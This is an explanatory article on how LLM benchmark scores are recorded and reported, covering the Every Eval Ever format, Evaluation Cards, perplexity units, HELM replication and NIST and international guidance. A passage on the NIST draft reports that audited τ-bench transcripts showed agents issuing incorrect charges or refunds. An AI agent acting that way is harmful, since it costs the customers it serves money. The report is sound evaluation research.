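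The label "13a" is just as cryptic, but it refers to one public rule that thousands of papers share. Evaluators, by contrast, write new extraction code for each benchmark and often revise it. On the Taiwanese leaderboard, the label "box" would have been the same before and after the developers removed the fallback that had affected 185 scores. A version number could have distinguished the two versions if the developers had remembered to change it.

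The harness's configuration file is the fuller record. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026) describes a Portuguese leaderboard built on the same harness, where each task has a file specifying the benchmark, the prompt template and how to get an answer from the model's output. Biderman and colleagues published such files for their own comparisons and stated the harness version, 0.4.2. According to *Redefining Evaluation Standards* (2025), users of a Korean evaluation toolkit can reproduce published scores to within 1% by matching the configuration, including prompts and judge settings.

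Configuration files and saved logs can hold details that don't fit on one line, but they are separate from the score, so someone who copies a number from a results table into another paper or a policy document can easily leave them out.

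## Every Eval Ever: a shared format for results

One way to keep a score with its settings is to store both in the same file. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies, launched a file format for this in February 2026. Its June paper, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), describes the format and the public database that uses it.

Every Eval Ever records existing results. It isn't a harness, so it doesn't run models or mark answers. Contributors take a result from a harness log, a leaderboard or a paper and rewrite it as a record with standard fields. Converters do this automatically for HELM, the EleutherAI harness and UK AISI's Inspect, and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. A validator then checks that each record has the required fields.

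### What a record contains

A record covers one run of one model. Its five blocks of fields describe the source, the model, the configuration, the results and, optionally, the individual answers. The table shows an invented record for a 200-question quiz about tides. The last column follows version 0.2.2 of the format for the main fields and version 0.2.0 for the fields nested inside them.

| Field | Example | Meaning | Required |
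|---|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | 0.2.2 | Version of the format | Yes |
| `evaluation_id` | tides_quiz/example/coast-7b/1780000000 | Identifier for this run | Yes |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | 1780000000 | When someone created the record, in seconds since 1970 | Yes |
| `eval_library` | lm_eval, 0.4.2 | Harness and its version | Yes |
| `source_type` | evaluation_run | A direct run, not a number from a paper or leaderboard | Yes |
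| `source_organization_name` | Harbour Lab | Who supplied the result | Yes |
| `evaluator_relationship` | third_party | The evaluator didn't develop the model | Yes |
| `model_info` | Coast-7B, example/coast-7b | Name and identifier of the model | Yes |
| `inference_engine` | vLLM, 0.6.0 | Software that ran the model | No |
| `temperature` | 0 | Randomness of the model's word choice | No |
| `max_tokens` | 512 | Longest reply allowed | No |
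| `evaluation_name` | tides_quiz | Benchmark or task | Yes |
| `source_data` | Tides Quiz, 200 questions | Dataset and its size | Name only |
| `metric_id` | exact_match | Standard name of the metric | No |
| `lower_is_better` | false | Direction of the score | Yes |
| `score` | 0.71 | The result | Yes |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Path to a second file | Where to find the individual answers | No |

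A reader of this record knows who ran the test, which harness they used and what temperature they set, but not what the 0.71 is a fraction of. It could mean 142 correct answers out of 200 questions, or 71 correct answers out of the 100 replies the harness could read.

Maintainers never overwrite the score in an accepted record. If someone finds a mistake, they submit a new record, and the old one stays in the database with a pointer to its replacement. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a reason. The database also keeps conflicting results, such as LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores from 2023, each with the name of its harness. Nobody had disputed a record by the time Batzner and colleagues wrote their paper, so the correction procedure was still a proposal.

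### Where the scoring details go

The field reference has a clear place for some parts of scoring provenance and none for others.

| Detail | Main record | File of individual answers | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule | Optional metric parameters or free-text extras | `answer_attribution`, with the method and the extracted value | Only in the second file, which is optional |
| Scorer version | Harness version only | No separate field | Harness version, but "unknown" is allowed |
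| Judge settings | `llm_scoring` | No separate field | No |
| Denominator rule | Free-text extras | Readers may be able to infer it from marks and errors | No |

The file of individual answers documents extraction much better than the main record does. It could show that the harness took the letter B from the end of a reply, which would settle whether it used the first or last capital letter in the tides example. A contributor who submits only the main record has to describe the extraction rule in an optional field, where contributors may word it differently and software can't easily compare the entries.

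The harness version is not a reliable record of how a result was scored. EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects comments on version 0.2.2 of the format from a public review in 2026, gives an example in which both the harness and its version are "unknown", which fills a required field but provides no information. Even a correct version number may not identify the scorer, because evaluators can change the scoring code for one task without releasing a new version of the harness.

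The format covers model judges in more detail. In version 0.2.0, a contributor who fills in the judge block must name at least one judge and give the prompt. Optional fields record each judge's temperature and weight, and how to combine several verdicts (majority vote, average, weighted average or median). There is no option for requiring all judges to agree, and no standard place to record what happens when a judge refuses to answer or writes an unreadable grade.

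The public review had 79 open comments and no resolved ones. The metric identifier received the most comments, with nine, and none of the ten most-discussed fields was devoted to extraction or denominators. One reviewer pointed out that an average over several benchmarks has the same structure as a score on one benchmark, so software can't reliably distinguish the two. Another gave the example of a multilingual test whose separate language scores and overall average look like the same kind of result, so anyone who averages all of them counts every language twice.

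### What conversion can lose

Inspect and the EleutherAI harness save different information, so some gaps in a record depend on which tool the results came from. The comparison below is based on Batzner and colleagues' description of what their converters read.

| Part of the log | Inspect | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Versions of the packages used | Version of the harness |
| Setup | Task arguments, solver steps and generation settings | Dataset and generation settings for each task |
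| Scorer | Results grouped by scorer, with the judge's model and prompt if available | Name of the metric and the filter, such as "exact_match,none" |
| Individual answers | Replies, scores, errors and combined scores for repeated questions | Prompts, targets, replies and marks, if the user turned on answer logging |

Inspect's log is the more detailed source for a result scored by a model judge. The converter copies the judge's model and prompt into the judge block. Batzner and colleagues don't mention it doing the same for a pattern scorer's regular expression, although that expression can determine whether a model passes or fails.

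With the EleutherAI harness, the converter separates the metric's name from the filter's name and saves the filter's name with each answer, though that name may not be very informative. Batzner and colleagues don't include the task's version number in the fields they list for the converter.

The converters also have to handle missing scores, and how they do so can change the denominator of an average. If an answer in an EleutherAI log has no numeric score, the converter gives it a zero and labels it incorrect. A reader who later averages the individual scores would count a failure of the scoring code as a failure of the model.

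When a score is missing, Inspect's converter instead compares the reply with the reference answer. In UK AISI's four-question example, Inspect reports 50% because it leaves out two questions, one where the scorer crashed and one where the judge's grade was unreadable. If neither reply matches its reference word for word, the converter would probably mark both wrong, and the individual answers would average 25%. The main record would still contain the 50%, with no denominator field to explain the difference.

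A similar mismatch can arise for multiple-choice questions. The converter for the EleutherAI harness lists the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. But the harness can also score by log-probability per byte, which picks "Ocean currents" instead of "Wind" in the tides example. The record could then list "Wind" as the answer next to the mark for "Ocean currents".

HELM spreads its information over several files, and the HELM converter uses exact-match scores for individual answers when they are available. On a benchmark with partial credit, those scores might not average to the main score. These problems leave the original log intact, so publishing it alongside the converted record would let readers check the conversion.

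### One loss and two perplexities

Even a complete record needs precise names for its metrics, as Batzner and colleagues show with perplexity. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If $L$ is the model's total loss on the text (the sum of its negative log-probabilities) and $N$ is the number of units in the text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

The units can be tokens, words or bytes. Suppose a text has 100 words, a tokeniser splits it into 128 tokens, and the total loss is 217.4. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens gives $e^{217.4/128}$, or 5.47, while dividing by the number of words gives $e^{217.4/100}$, or 8.79.

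Batzner and colleagues report these same two perplexities for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia text. The first came from a script for testing compressed models, and the second from the EleutherAI harness. The total loss was the same in both cases, so the last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Model | Per token | Per word | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
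| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |

If $T$ is the number of tokens and $W$ the number of words, the two versions are related by

$$\text{perplexity per word} = (\text{perplexity per token})^{T/W}$$

Converting per-token perplexity to per-word perplexity is exact, but it requires a token count, which a results table rarely includes. The count also differs between models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is about half of OPT-6.7B's per token but only 28% lower per word, because Llama's tokeniser splits the text into more pieces and each piece is easier to predict.

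A researcher might compress Llama-2-7B, measure a perplexity of 8.79 per word, and compare it with a published figure of 5.47 per token. The compression would seem to have badly damaged the model even if it had no effect.

Every Eval Ever prevents this mistake if contributors use the right metric name. The converter copies names such as `word_perplexity` unchanged from the EleutherAI harness. Contributors entered the records for the compression scripts by hand and chose a name that specified tokens as the unit. If a paper reports only "perplexity", the format can preserve that word, but the unit will still be missing.

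### Repeating HELM's results

With individual answers, researchers can investigate a disagreement without relying on metric names. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks. They converted HELM's official results and their own to the common format and compared the marks question by question.

Matching questions by a hash of the prompt and the first correct answer worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three involved Entity-Matching, where a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item.

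Both versions of Entity-Matching had 1,000 questions numbered the same way, but they had no questions in common. The team traced this to an update of pandas, a Python library for handling tables. The update changed the order of the rows before HELM drew its random sample, so the same random seed selected different products. Matching by question number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

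Pythia's official and new results on a reasoning benchmark differed for another reason. The official replies were all empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and got some credit. In the official run, each reply had started with a line break, which was also the stop signal, so HELM cut off everything after it. The converted record showed the empty replies but not the cause, so the team had to check HELM's own files and source code to find it. These indicated that the official run had used a different hosting service.

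On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed for each model. The benchmark samples replies at a temperature of 1.0, so some disagreement is normal. If two independent runs each have a probability $p$ of getting a question right, their marks agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For example, this equals 92% when $p$ is about 4%. The formula is only a rough guide, since the official files contain one reply per question and the new run produced five. But the agreement rate is plausible even if the scorer works correctly.

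Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues couldn't tell whether they came from the model's weights, arithmetic precision, the tokeniser or the software that ran the model. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* is slightly more positive, reporting that the team pinpointed the defects where results diverged. The agreement figures also compare marks rather than the text of answers, so two different wrong answers count as a match.

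### A large database with many blanks

By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. The model and benchmark counts overstate the variety. The 25 most-tested models include separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", separate entries for two spellings of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an entry for "Human". IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

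About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. A paper's results table may give the benchmark and score but not the temperature or the extraction rule, so a contributor who copies the table can't recover them.

Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors filled in each field, then averaged the rates across the 31 formats. The metric identifier was filled in 77% of the time, the inference platform 27%, and the temperature and maximum reply length 23% each. They don't give rates for extraction rules or judge settings.

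These averages give a small leaderboard as much weight as a source with more than 100,000 results. The inference platform is recorded for only 2,383 of roughly 229,600 results, or about 1%, which is much lower than its average. The share of results with a temperature could also be well below 23%. IBM Research's figures of 2% for platforms and less than 25% for temperature aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of results and the second is an average across formats. Presenting them together makes temperature seem much better documented.

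### Should a shared database accept incomplete records?

There is a strong case for accepting partial records of old results, because most papers in the database will never get a corrected settings table and demanding complete records would exclude them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the collected evaluations would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, and consider the lower figure unrealistic. The estimate assumes 1,000 short questions per evaluation and leaves out expensive agent tests. An old score with an incomplete record can still reveal a conflict that prompts someone to look for the cause.

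But accepting partial records gives contributors little reason to finish them. The validator accepts a score without its extraction rule, so a user who downloads thousands of rows may treat scores as comparable when they aren't. Batzner told IBM Research that reporting practices shift once a community sets a standard, but the slow uptake of SacreBLEU is a less encouraging precedent.

It would be better to require more detail about new runs than about results copied from old papers. The format already separates the two through `source_type`, and it has conditional requirements, such as the judge's prompt when a contributor fills in the judge block. It could likewise require an extraction rule and a denominator rule whenever the contributor ran the evaluation. Someone who has just run a harness can still find those details, but someone copying a table from a 2022 paper usually can't.

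This would discourage some contributors, especially those with their own scripts. Converters could reduce the work by copying the scoring function and its settings from the log, much as SacreBLEU prints its own signature. Where that fails, "not recorded" is better than a blank, which might also mean the rule doesn't apply.

### Publishing through Hugging Face

A detailed record is of little use if people see only the score on a model's web page. Hugging Face launched Community Evals in the same month as Every Eval Ever. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes how its benchmark pages automatically collect scores from model pages. A benchmark's owner publishes a file, in a format based on Inspect's, that specifies how to run the test. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and the site keeps a version history.

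According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a submission needs to include only the benchmark, the task and the value. The date, the source and a free-text note about the setup are optional. Even the unit can be unclear, since one of Hugging Face's examples gives a value of 20.90 and another gives 0.412. The first seems to be a percentage and the second a fraction.

EvalEval has built a converter that sends results from its database to these pages. The converter, described in *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, copies the dataset, task, score and date, and adds a link to the full record. It supports four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam. Before submitting anything, it checks for existing scores on the same benchmark and task, flags conflicts, and waits for the user's approval.

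The link lets a reader get from a score to the harness version and, where available, the individual answers. But people can still copy the score elsewhere without its settings. Model developers can also close proposed submissions or hide results on their own pages, so a missing score doesn't mean nobody tested the model.

The word "verified" has two meanings in this system. On Hugging Face, it means that the evaluation ran on the company's computing service using Inspect. In EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, it means only that an organisation's official account submitted the results. Neither guarantees that the scorer read the answers correctly.

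There are some signs of adoption outside the coalition. Berriche and colleagues exported their cybersecurity results to the format, and Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, has a proposal to base its own evaluation results on it. There is less evidence that model developers have adopted it. EvalEval calls on all of them to submit data but doesn't name any that have. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, which presents the records with warnings about gaps, classifies 8% of its 134,652 distinct results as coming from the models' developers. That figure doesn't measure adoption by developers, because volunteers can also copy developers' scores from papers.

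## Evaluation Cards and other reporting templates

A record in the Every Eval Ever format can have half its fields blank, and someone who sees only the score won't know they are blank. In June 2026 EvalEval, the coalition behind the format, released Evaluation Cards, a website that shows scores together with what is missing from their records.

According to the EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on*, Evaluation Cards combines the run records in Every Eval Ever with a second collection, Auto-BenchmarkCards, which describes what each benchmark measures and its known limitations. Evaluation Cards doesn't run any tests itself. Two of the principles in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* are that the site never estimates a missing score and that it keeps a developer's score and an outsider's score for the same model in separate rows.

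### From a benchmark family to a metric

The site categorizes each score at five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A composite is a suite of several benchmarks, a split is one part of a benchmark's questions, and a metric is the type of score, such as accuracy.

For example, one record from HELM contains six numbers for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Five are scores on separate benchmarks, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, and the sixth is a mean of 0.634. The site splits the record into six results and lists the MMLU-Pro score beside those from other organisations. It labels the mean as a summary and leaves it out of averages over the whole collection. This addresses a complaint from Every Eval Ever's reviewers that software couldn't distinguish an average from a benchmark score.

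Filing scores correctly depends on recognising when two names mean the same thing. The Evaluation Cards team checked a sample of 200 names of each type and found that its matching software was right for 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. A matching error could separate scores that belong together, or put results from different tests side by side so that they seem to conflict.

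### Four signals and two displays

The site calculates four signals from these records.

| Signal | Question | What the site checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run the test again? | Whether the record gives a short list of settings |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | The average over 28 fields, each scored from 0 to 1 |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Whether it was the developer or an outsider, and whether anyone else reported it |
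| Comparability | Do several reports agree? | Whether the scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

The team based the fields on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with people who run or use evaluations. It reports ten interviews in some places and twelve in another, and its list of interviewees has twelve entries.

The signals are not grades, and the team set no pass marks for them, partly because it worried that developers would present a thoroughly completed form as evidence of a good test.

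Readers can choose between two displays of the same record. The research display lists individual fields, with warnings such as "Scores diverge by 0.07 across different setups: Temperature, Shot Count". The summary display, which is the default, puts the warnings into plain language for regulators and other non-technical readers. Interviewees were generally positive, and one policy specialist praised the time it saved. However, the team recruited interviewees through its own networks, so their responses are weak evidence of how people outside those networks would find it.

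The summary display leaves out most of the information about scoring. When a model judge marked the replies, the research display can show the judge's settings, but the summary display reduces the metric to one sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher." An official who read only that sentence would learn the direction of the scale but not what marked the replies.

The plain-language version can also misstate what information is missing. The team's example of a reproducibility warning is "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." In June, the reproducibility signal checked an ordinary test's temperature and maximum reply length, not how the model was prompted.

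### The 5% warning

The comparability warning appears when

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{top of the scale} - \text{bottom of the scale}} > 0.05$$

The site applies this test to scores that one organisation obtained with different settings, and again to scores from different organisations. For example, three organisations reported GPT-5's results on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and their scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On a scale from 0 to 100, that gives

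$$\frac{98.9 - 84.7}{100 - 0} = 0.142$$

so the site shows a warning.

The rule would have been useful in 2023. If three organisations had published MMLU scores, each using a different one of the three implementations that Hugging Face compared, six of the eight models would have received a warning. LLaMA-65B would have received one because its scores differed by 14.9 points. Falcon-40B would not, because its scores differed by only 4.4 points, but a reader comparing the two models would have seen that LLaMA-65B's score was in doubt.

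A fixed 5% threshold ignores sampling error, however. Suppose two evaluators each draw 200 questions from the same large pool, and the model can answer 75% of the pool. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. They would differ by more than five points over a fifth of the time, through luck alone. With 10,000 questions each, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, so a four-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the site would show no warning.

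Luck matters more as reports accumulate, because the formula uses the highest and lowest scores. If five evaluators each used 200 questions, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about seven points on average by chance. A popular model could therefore receive warnings just because many people tested it.

A five-point gap also means different things on different tests. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in one report and 95% in another has answered five times as many of them in the second, but the four-point gap is too small to trigger a warning. Perplexity has no upper limit, so the formula doesn't work for it unless someone sets a limit. The team lists separate thresholds for different metrics as a possible extension.

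A warning can also come from a filing mistake. In one of the team's examples, Llama 3.2 has an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the example doesn't include the model size for either score.

### The June 2026 audit

The team used the signals to audit the whole collection in June. It reported 101,843 results in its summary and 101,955 in its detailed account. The second figure matches the June count in the EvalEval Coalition's quick-start guide. The difference between the two figures is too small to affect the findings.

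The reproducibility check covered 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one required setting. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the check also required the harness, the plan for the run and its limits. No record gave the plan or the limits.

Developers' own results had the least complete records. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

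The 96.5% figure partly reflects how the team defined the check. In June, the check required a temperature and a reply length for every ordinary test, even those scored from log-probabilities, where the model doesn't write a reply. A fully documented log-probability score could therefore have counted as a gap.

Some blanks probably also arose when contributors copied results into the database. The GPT-4o record lists HELM's version as "unknown", although HELM's developers have been unusually open about their prompts and outputs. The team argues that the gaps come from the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources, which is likely true of scores copied from papers that don't report settings.

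The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, with three of 28 fields filled in. Completeness depended mostly on whether the team had an automatic card for the benchmark, rather than on the people who built it. The team had cards for 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. No benchmark could score much higher than 93%, because two of the 28 fields were blank for all of them.

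### Why divergence was both 7.2% and 51.9%

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had only one reporting party, so the site had no second score for comparison. The team reports two divergence rates for the remaining pairs. The approximate counts below follow from the team's percentages.

| | Pairs of model and benchmark | Groups with the same metric |
|---|---|---|
| With several reporters | About 900 | 181 |
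| With a warning | About 65 | 94 |
| Share with a warning | 7.2% | 51.9% |

The team introduces the second rate with the word "equivalently", but the two rates measure different things. If two organisations test the same model on the same benchmark but report different metrics or use different splits, that model-benchmark pair counts towards the 900 but probably adds nothing to the 181. One pair can also include several metrics, which would explain how 65 pairs produced 94 warnings.

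The 51.9% figure better reflects how often two organisations disagree when they report the same measurement. The 7.2% figure makes agreement look much more common than it was, because it seems to count pairs without comparable scores as free of disagreement. Neither rate necessarily applies to the 98.2% of pairs with only one reporter, since evaluators don't choose at random which models to retest.

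The website's data and rules have since changed. EvalEval now reports that 78% of results leave out at least one setting that applies to them, and that 21% diverge between parties. The new reproducibility check has different requirements, so the fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting has improved. The EvalEval Coalition's guide for policymakers puts the share of scores with complete setup documentation at about 3%, which fits the June figures, while the home page implies 22%. Anyone quoting one of these numbers needs to give the date and the rule that produced it.

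### How a score can pass without its scorer

The June version of the reproducibility check would pass an ordinary result with a temperature and a maximum reply length, even if the record said nothing about how the harness found the answer. The current version is stricter. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items:

- decoding settings, such as temperature
- reasoning budget
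- output length
- harness
- harness version
- context handling
- test set
- number of attempts

Some items apply only to certain tests. A result scored from log-probabilities doesn't need decoding settings or an output length, and this exemption corrects the problem with the June rule. If a record gives the scoring method, the site uses it to determine which other items apply. The site doesn't require the method, though, and the list has no item for the extraction rule, the model judge or the denominator rule.

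Several of the items are also easy to satisfy. Stating the number of questions counts as disclosing the test set. Naming a task in the EleutherAI harness counts as disclosing both the harness and its version, although the code behind a task's name can change, as it did for MMLU in 2023. The definition only requires a field to be filled, and doesn't address whether "unknown" is acceptable.

Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench with exact match and 80.0% with prefix match. Reports of the two scores would have identical entries for every item on the list, so both could follow these rules fully without stating which matching method was used.

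The comparability warning might not help either, because the site compares only scores filed under the same metric. If the contributors call the metrics "exact match" and "prefix match", the site never compares their scores. If both write "accuracy", the 79.7-point gap triggers a warning. But the site explains a warning by listing the settings that differ, and none of the settings it can list would differ here.

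Keeping differently named metrics apart is still sensible, since merging them would create false conflicts. The site preserves HELM's name for its MMLU-Pro metric, "COT correct", because it shows that the model reasoned before answering. But this approach relies on names in place of scoring rules, and "accuracy" could refer to almost any rule.

The team had drawn 730 recommendations from 52 papers in its literature review, and the resulting checklist has better questions. It covers how an evaluation classifies refusals, malformed outputs, partial answers and parser failures, as well as a judge's model, prompt and validation. The database mostly lacks standard fields for these answers, so software can't easily check them.

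There is a reasonable case for keeping the reproducibility check short. Requiring an extraction rule would probably push the failure rate close to 100%, and a warning on nearly every result wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A separate signal for scoring would avoid this. The EvalEval Coalition already advises developers to link to runnable code or a configuration file, which would usually reveal the scorer. Doing so is more useful than satisfying the eight items, but it doesn't count toward the reproducibility signal.

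### What three other templates ask about scoring

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal from Evaluation Cards, despite the similar name. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a form that summarises one model's results. They write that reports should specify how outputs are processed, scored and aggregated, but their form has a single column for this, headed "Metric".

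They tried it on three models, searching technical reports, release blogs and developer documentation for the information.

| Model | Capability results | Results with no metric found | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 9 | 0 | Exact Match |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | 6 | Accuracy |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | 13 | – |

OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did best, though Dhar and colleagues often had to look up cited papers and benchmark websites to find which metric its developers had used. Its column is complete, but the entry for the MATH benchmark is just "Flex EM", which suggests a lenient form of exact match but doesn't show which answers would count as matches.

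The form also handles unknown prompting methods badly. It has a column for scores obtained without solved examples and another for "Alternative Prompting". When the researchers couldn't establish how a model had been prompted, they put the score under "Alternative Prompting". All 13 Gemini scores are there, so a reader could easily conclude that Google used a special prompt. A "not recorded" entry would have been more accurate.

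BenchmarkCards documents benchmarks rather than models. Auto-BenchmarkCards, the version that supplies Evaluation Cards, has fields for the metrics, how to calculate them and how to interpret the scores. The card for GPQA describes the calculation as simple accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. That description applies equally well whether answers were scored by log-probability, a strict pattern or a model judge.

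A more detailed card could specify the official scorer, which would give evaluators a common rule. It still couldn't show whether a particular evaluator had followed that rule, because the card is written once for the benchmark and each new run can use different code. Dhar and colleagues therefore suggest linking benchmark cards from a model's report.

Eval Factsheets, also from 2025, covers the method of an evaluation. It lists the choice of judge among the critical details that papers often omit or describe inconsistently. Naming the judge describes scoring more directly than naming the metric, but a factsheet has the same limitation as a benchmark card. If it names the intended judge, it doesn't record that a provider replaced that judge before a later run.

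Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose ReproEvalCard, a template for systems that pass a question through several steps. Of the 55 papers they examined, 75% lacked controls for randomness and 61% lacked a trace of the intermediate steps. A trace would help with scoring disputes if it included the system's reply and the answer extracted from it.

### Who will fill in the forms?

One objection to all these templates is that they are voluntary, and busy people leave voluntary forms blank. The audit supports this, since developers' records contained none of the basic settings in the 180 cases where both sides had reported. A longer form would mean more work for the same people.

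Evaluation Cards argues that nobody should have to fill in the same information twice. Its software collects run records from logs and leaderboards and generates benchmark cards from existing documentation. A checking program then flags statements that the sources may not support. This seems to work well for benchmark descriptions, judging by the rise in completeness from 11% to 93% on the GPT-5 page.

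However, automatic extraction can't recover unpublished information. Dhar and colleagues searched Gemini's documentation by hand and found no metric for any of the 13 results, so a program reading the same pages would have had nothing to extract. The automatic checks also test whether a statement is accurate, not whether it omits something important, so "simple accuracy" would pass.

To fill this gap for their own results, developers would have to share their logs or at least their scoring code. Evaluation Cards can show readers that developers haven't done so, but it can't make them do it.

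## What government guidance asks evaluators to disclose

Most official guidance on disclosing how developers score their tests is voluntary, including guidance from the United States, Canada and an international network of government institutes. The EU's AI Act, however, is binding law, and a code of practice linked to it commits the companies that signed it.

### The American draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and intended for technical staff. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

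*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton researchers, quotes several of the draft's reporting practices. The NIST draft advises evaluators to document their protocol settings and to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator could therefore claim to follow the draft without publishing any individual scores or replies.

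Scores for each question show where two evaluators disagree, but readers usually need the models' responses to see why. Hugging Face's staff found the faults in the DROP benchmark by reading what the models had written, because scores of zero alone wouldn't have explained them.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as necessary for judging whether an agent is safe. When they had a language model audit transcripts from the customer service benchmark τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund, which the final scores didn't show.

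They also found that grading errors can distort measurements other than accuracy. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on every task and succeeds on 90% of them, but the scorer wrongly marks a further 10% of the tasks as failures. Its recorded success rate is 80%, so it looks overconfident even though its confidence was exactly right. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, the agents' predictions of their own success looked better in almost every case.

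NIST does not seem to have finalised AI 800-2. The centre's news page listed no final version in early December 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted the January notice. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On November 24 it asked for comments on a different draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task.

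This centre is unlikely to make disclosure compulsory, because its stated role is to help industry develop voluntary standards and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Government purchasing is a more plausible route. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A buyer can make a voluntary practice a contract requirement, although NIST does not mention this in its summary of the agreement.

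### Should every model have the same grader?

The government institutes that tested model judges in ten languages have renamed their network and published their first best-practice guide. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide in July, after a meeting in Seoul. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU.

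*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It represents an agreed position, but following it is voluntary. Its clearest rule on scoring is that "evaluation of outputs should always be comparable", which means using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. Otherwise, a gap between two models' scores might come from differences in grading.

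The network allows more freedom with prompts. Evaluators comparing prompts have to keep the other settings fixed. To find out what a model can do, however, they may need a prompt that suits it, since a poor result with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about the model's ability.

This is a sensible division, but using the same grader doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose models A and B both answer 80% of questions correctly. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it accepts 98% of A's correct answers and only 85% of B's, because it often misreads B's format. A scores 78.4% and B scores 68.0%. The grader causes the entire 10.4-point gap, even though the evaluator followed the rule.

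The same thing happened to the Qwen models on the MATH-Hard leaderboard.

The network partly addresses this by telling evaluators to compare automatic marks with human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias. But a sample that represents the whole test can still hide a problem with one model. If nine models are like A, one is like B, and people check an equal number of replies from each, the grader will agree with the human checkers 97.4% of the time. Most evaluators would be happy with that figure. Checking B's replies separately would show only 88% agreement, which should lead evaluators to examine B's format.

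Changing the prompt can also solve the problem. On the Taiwanese leaderboard, a new prompt got Mistral-Large-675B to write answers that the extraction rule could parse, so the rule could stay the same.

Evaluators could also give each model its own extraction rule while keeping the same standard for a correct answer. That could be more accurate, but it would let an evaluator adjust a favoured model's rule until its score rose. A safer approach is to write one rule that can read all the formats and use it to re-score every model's stored replies, as Hugging Face did with Math-Verify. This follows the network's rule and removes much of the unfairness.

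### What the network wants evaluators to keep

The network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model's replies and the judge's verdicts. It also advises them to record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration and the commit hash, a code that identifies an exact version of the software. The guide has no separate item for the extraction rule, but someone could usually recover it from these records.

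But an evaluator could follow all this advice, keep the logs on a private server and publish only a percentage. The logs would help an auditor with access to them, but readers of the published result would still have to guess how the evaluator scored the answers.

The guide also asks evaluators to document how they combine the results of repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and the evaluator runs five independent attempts per question.

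| Rule for combining five attempts | Expected score (%) |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30 |
| Correct if at least one attempt succeeds | 83 |
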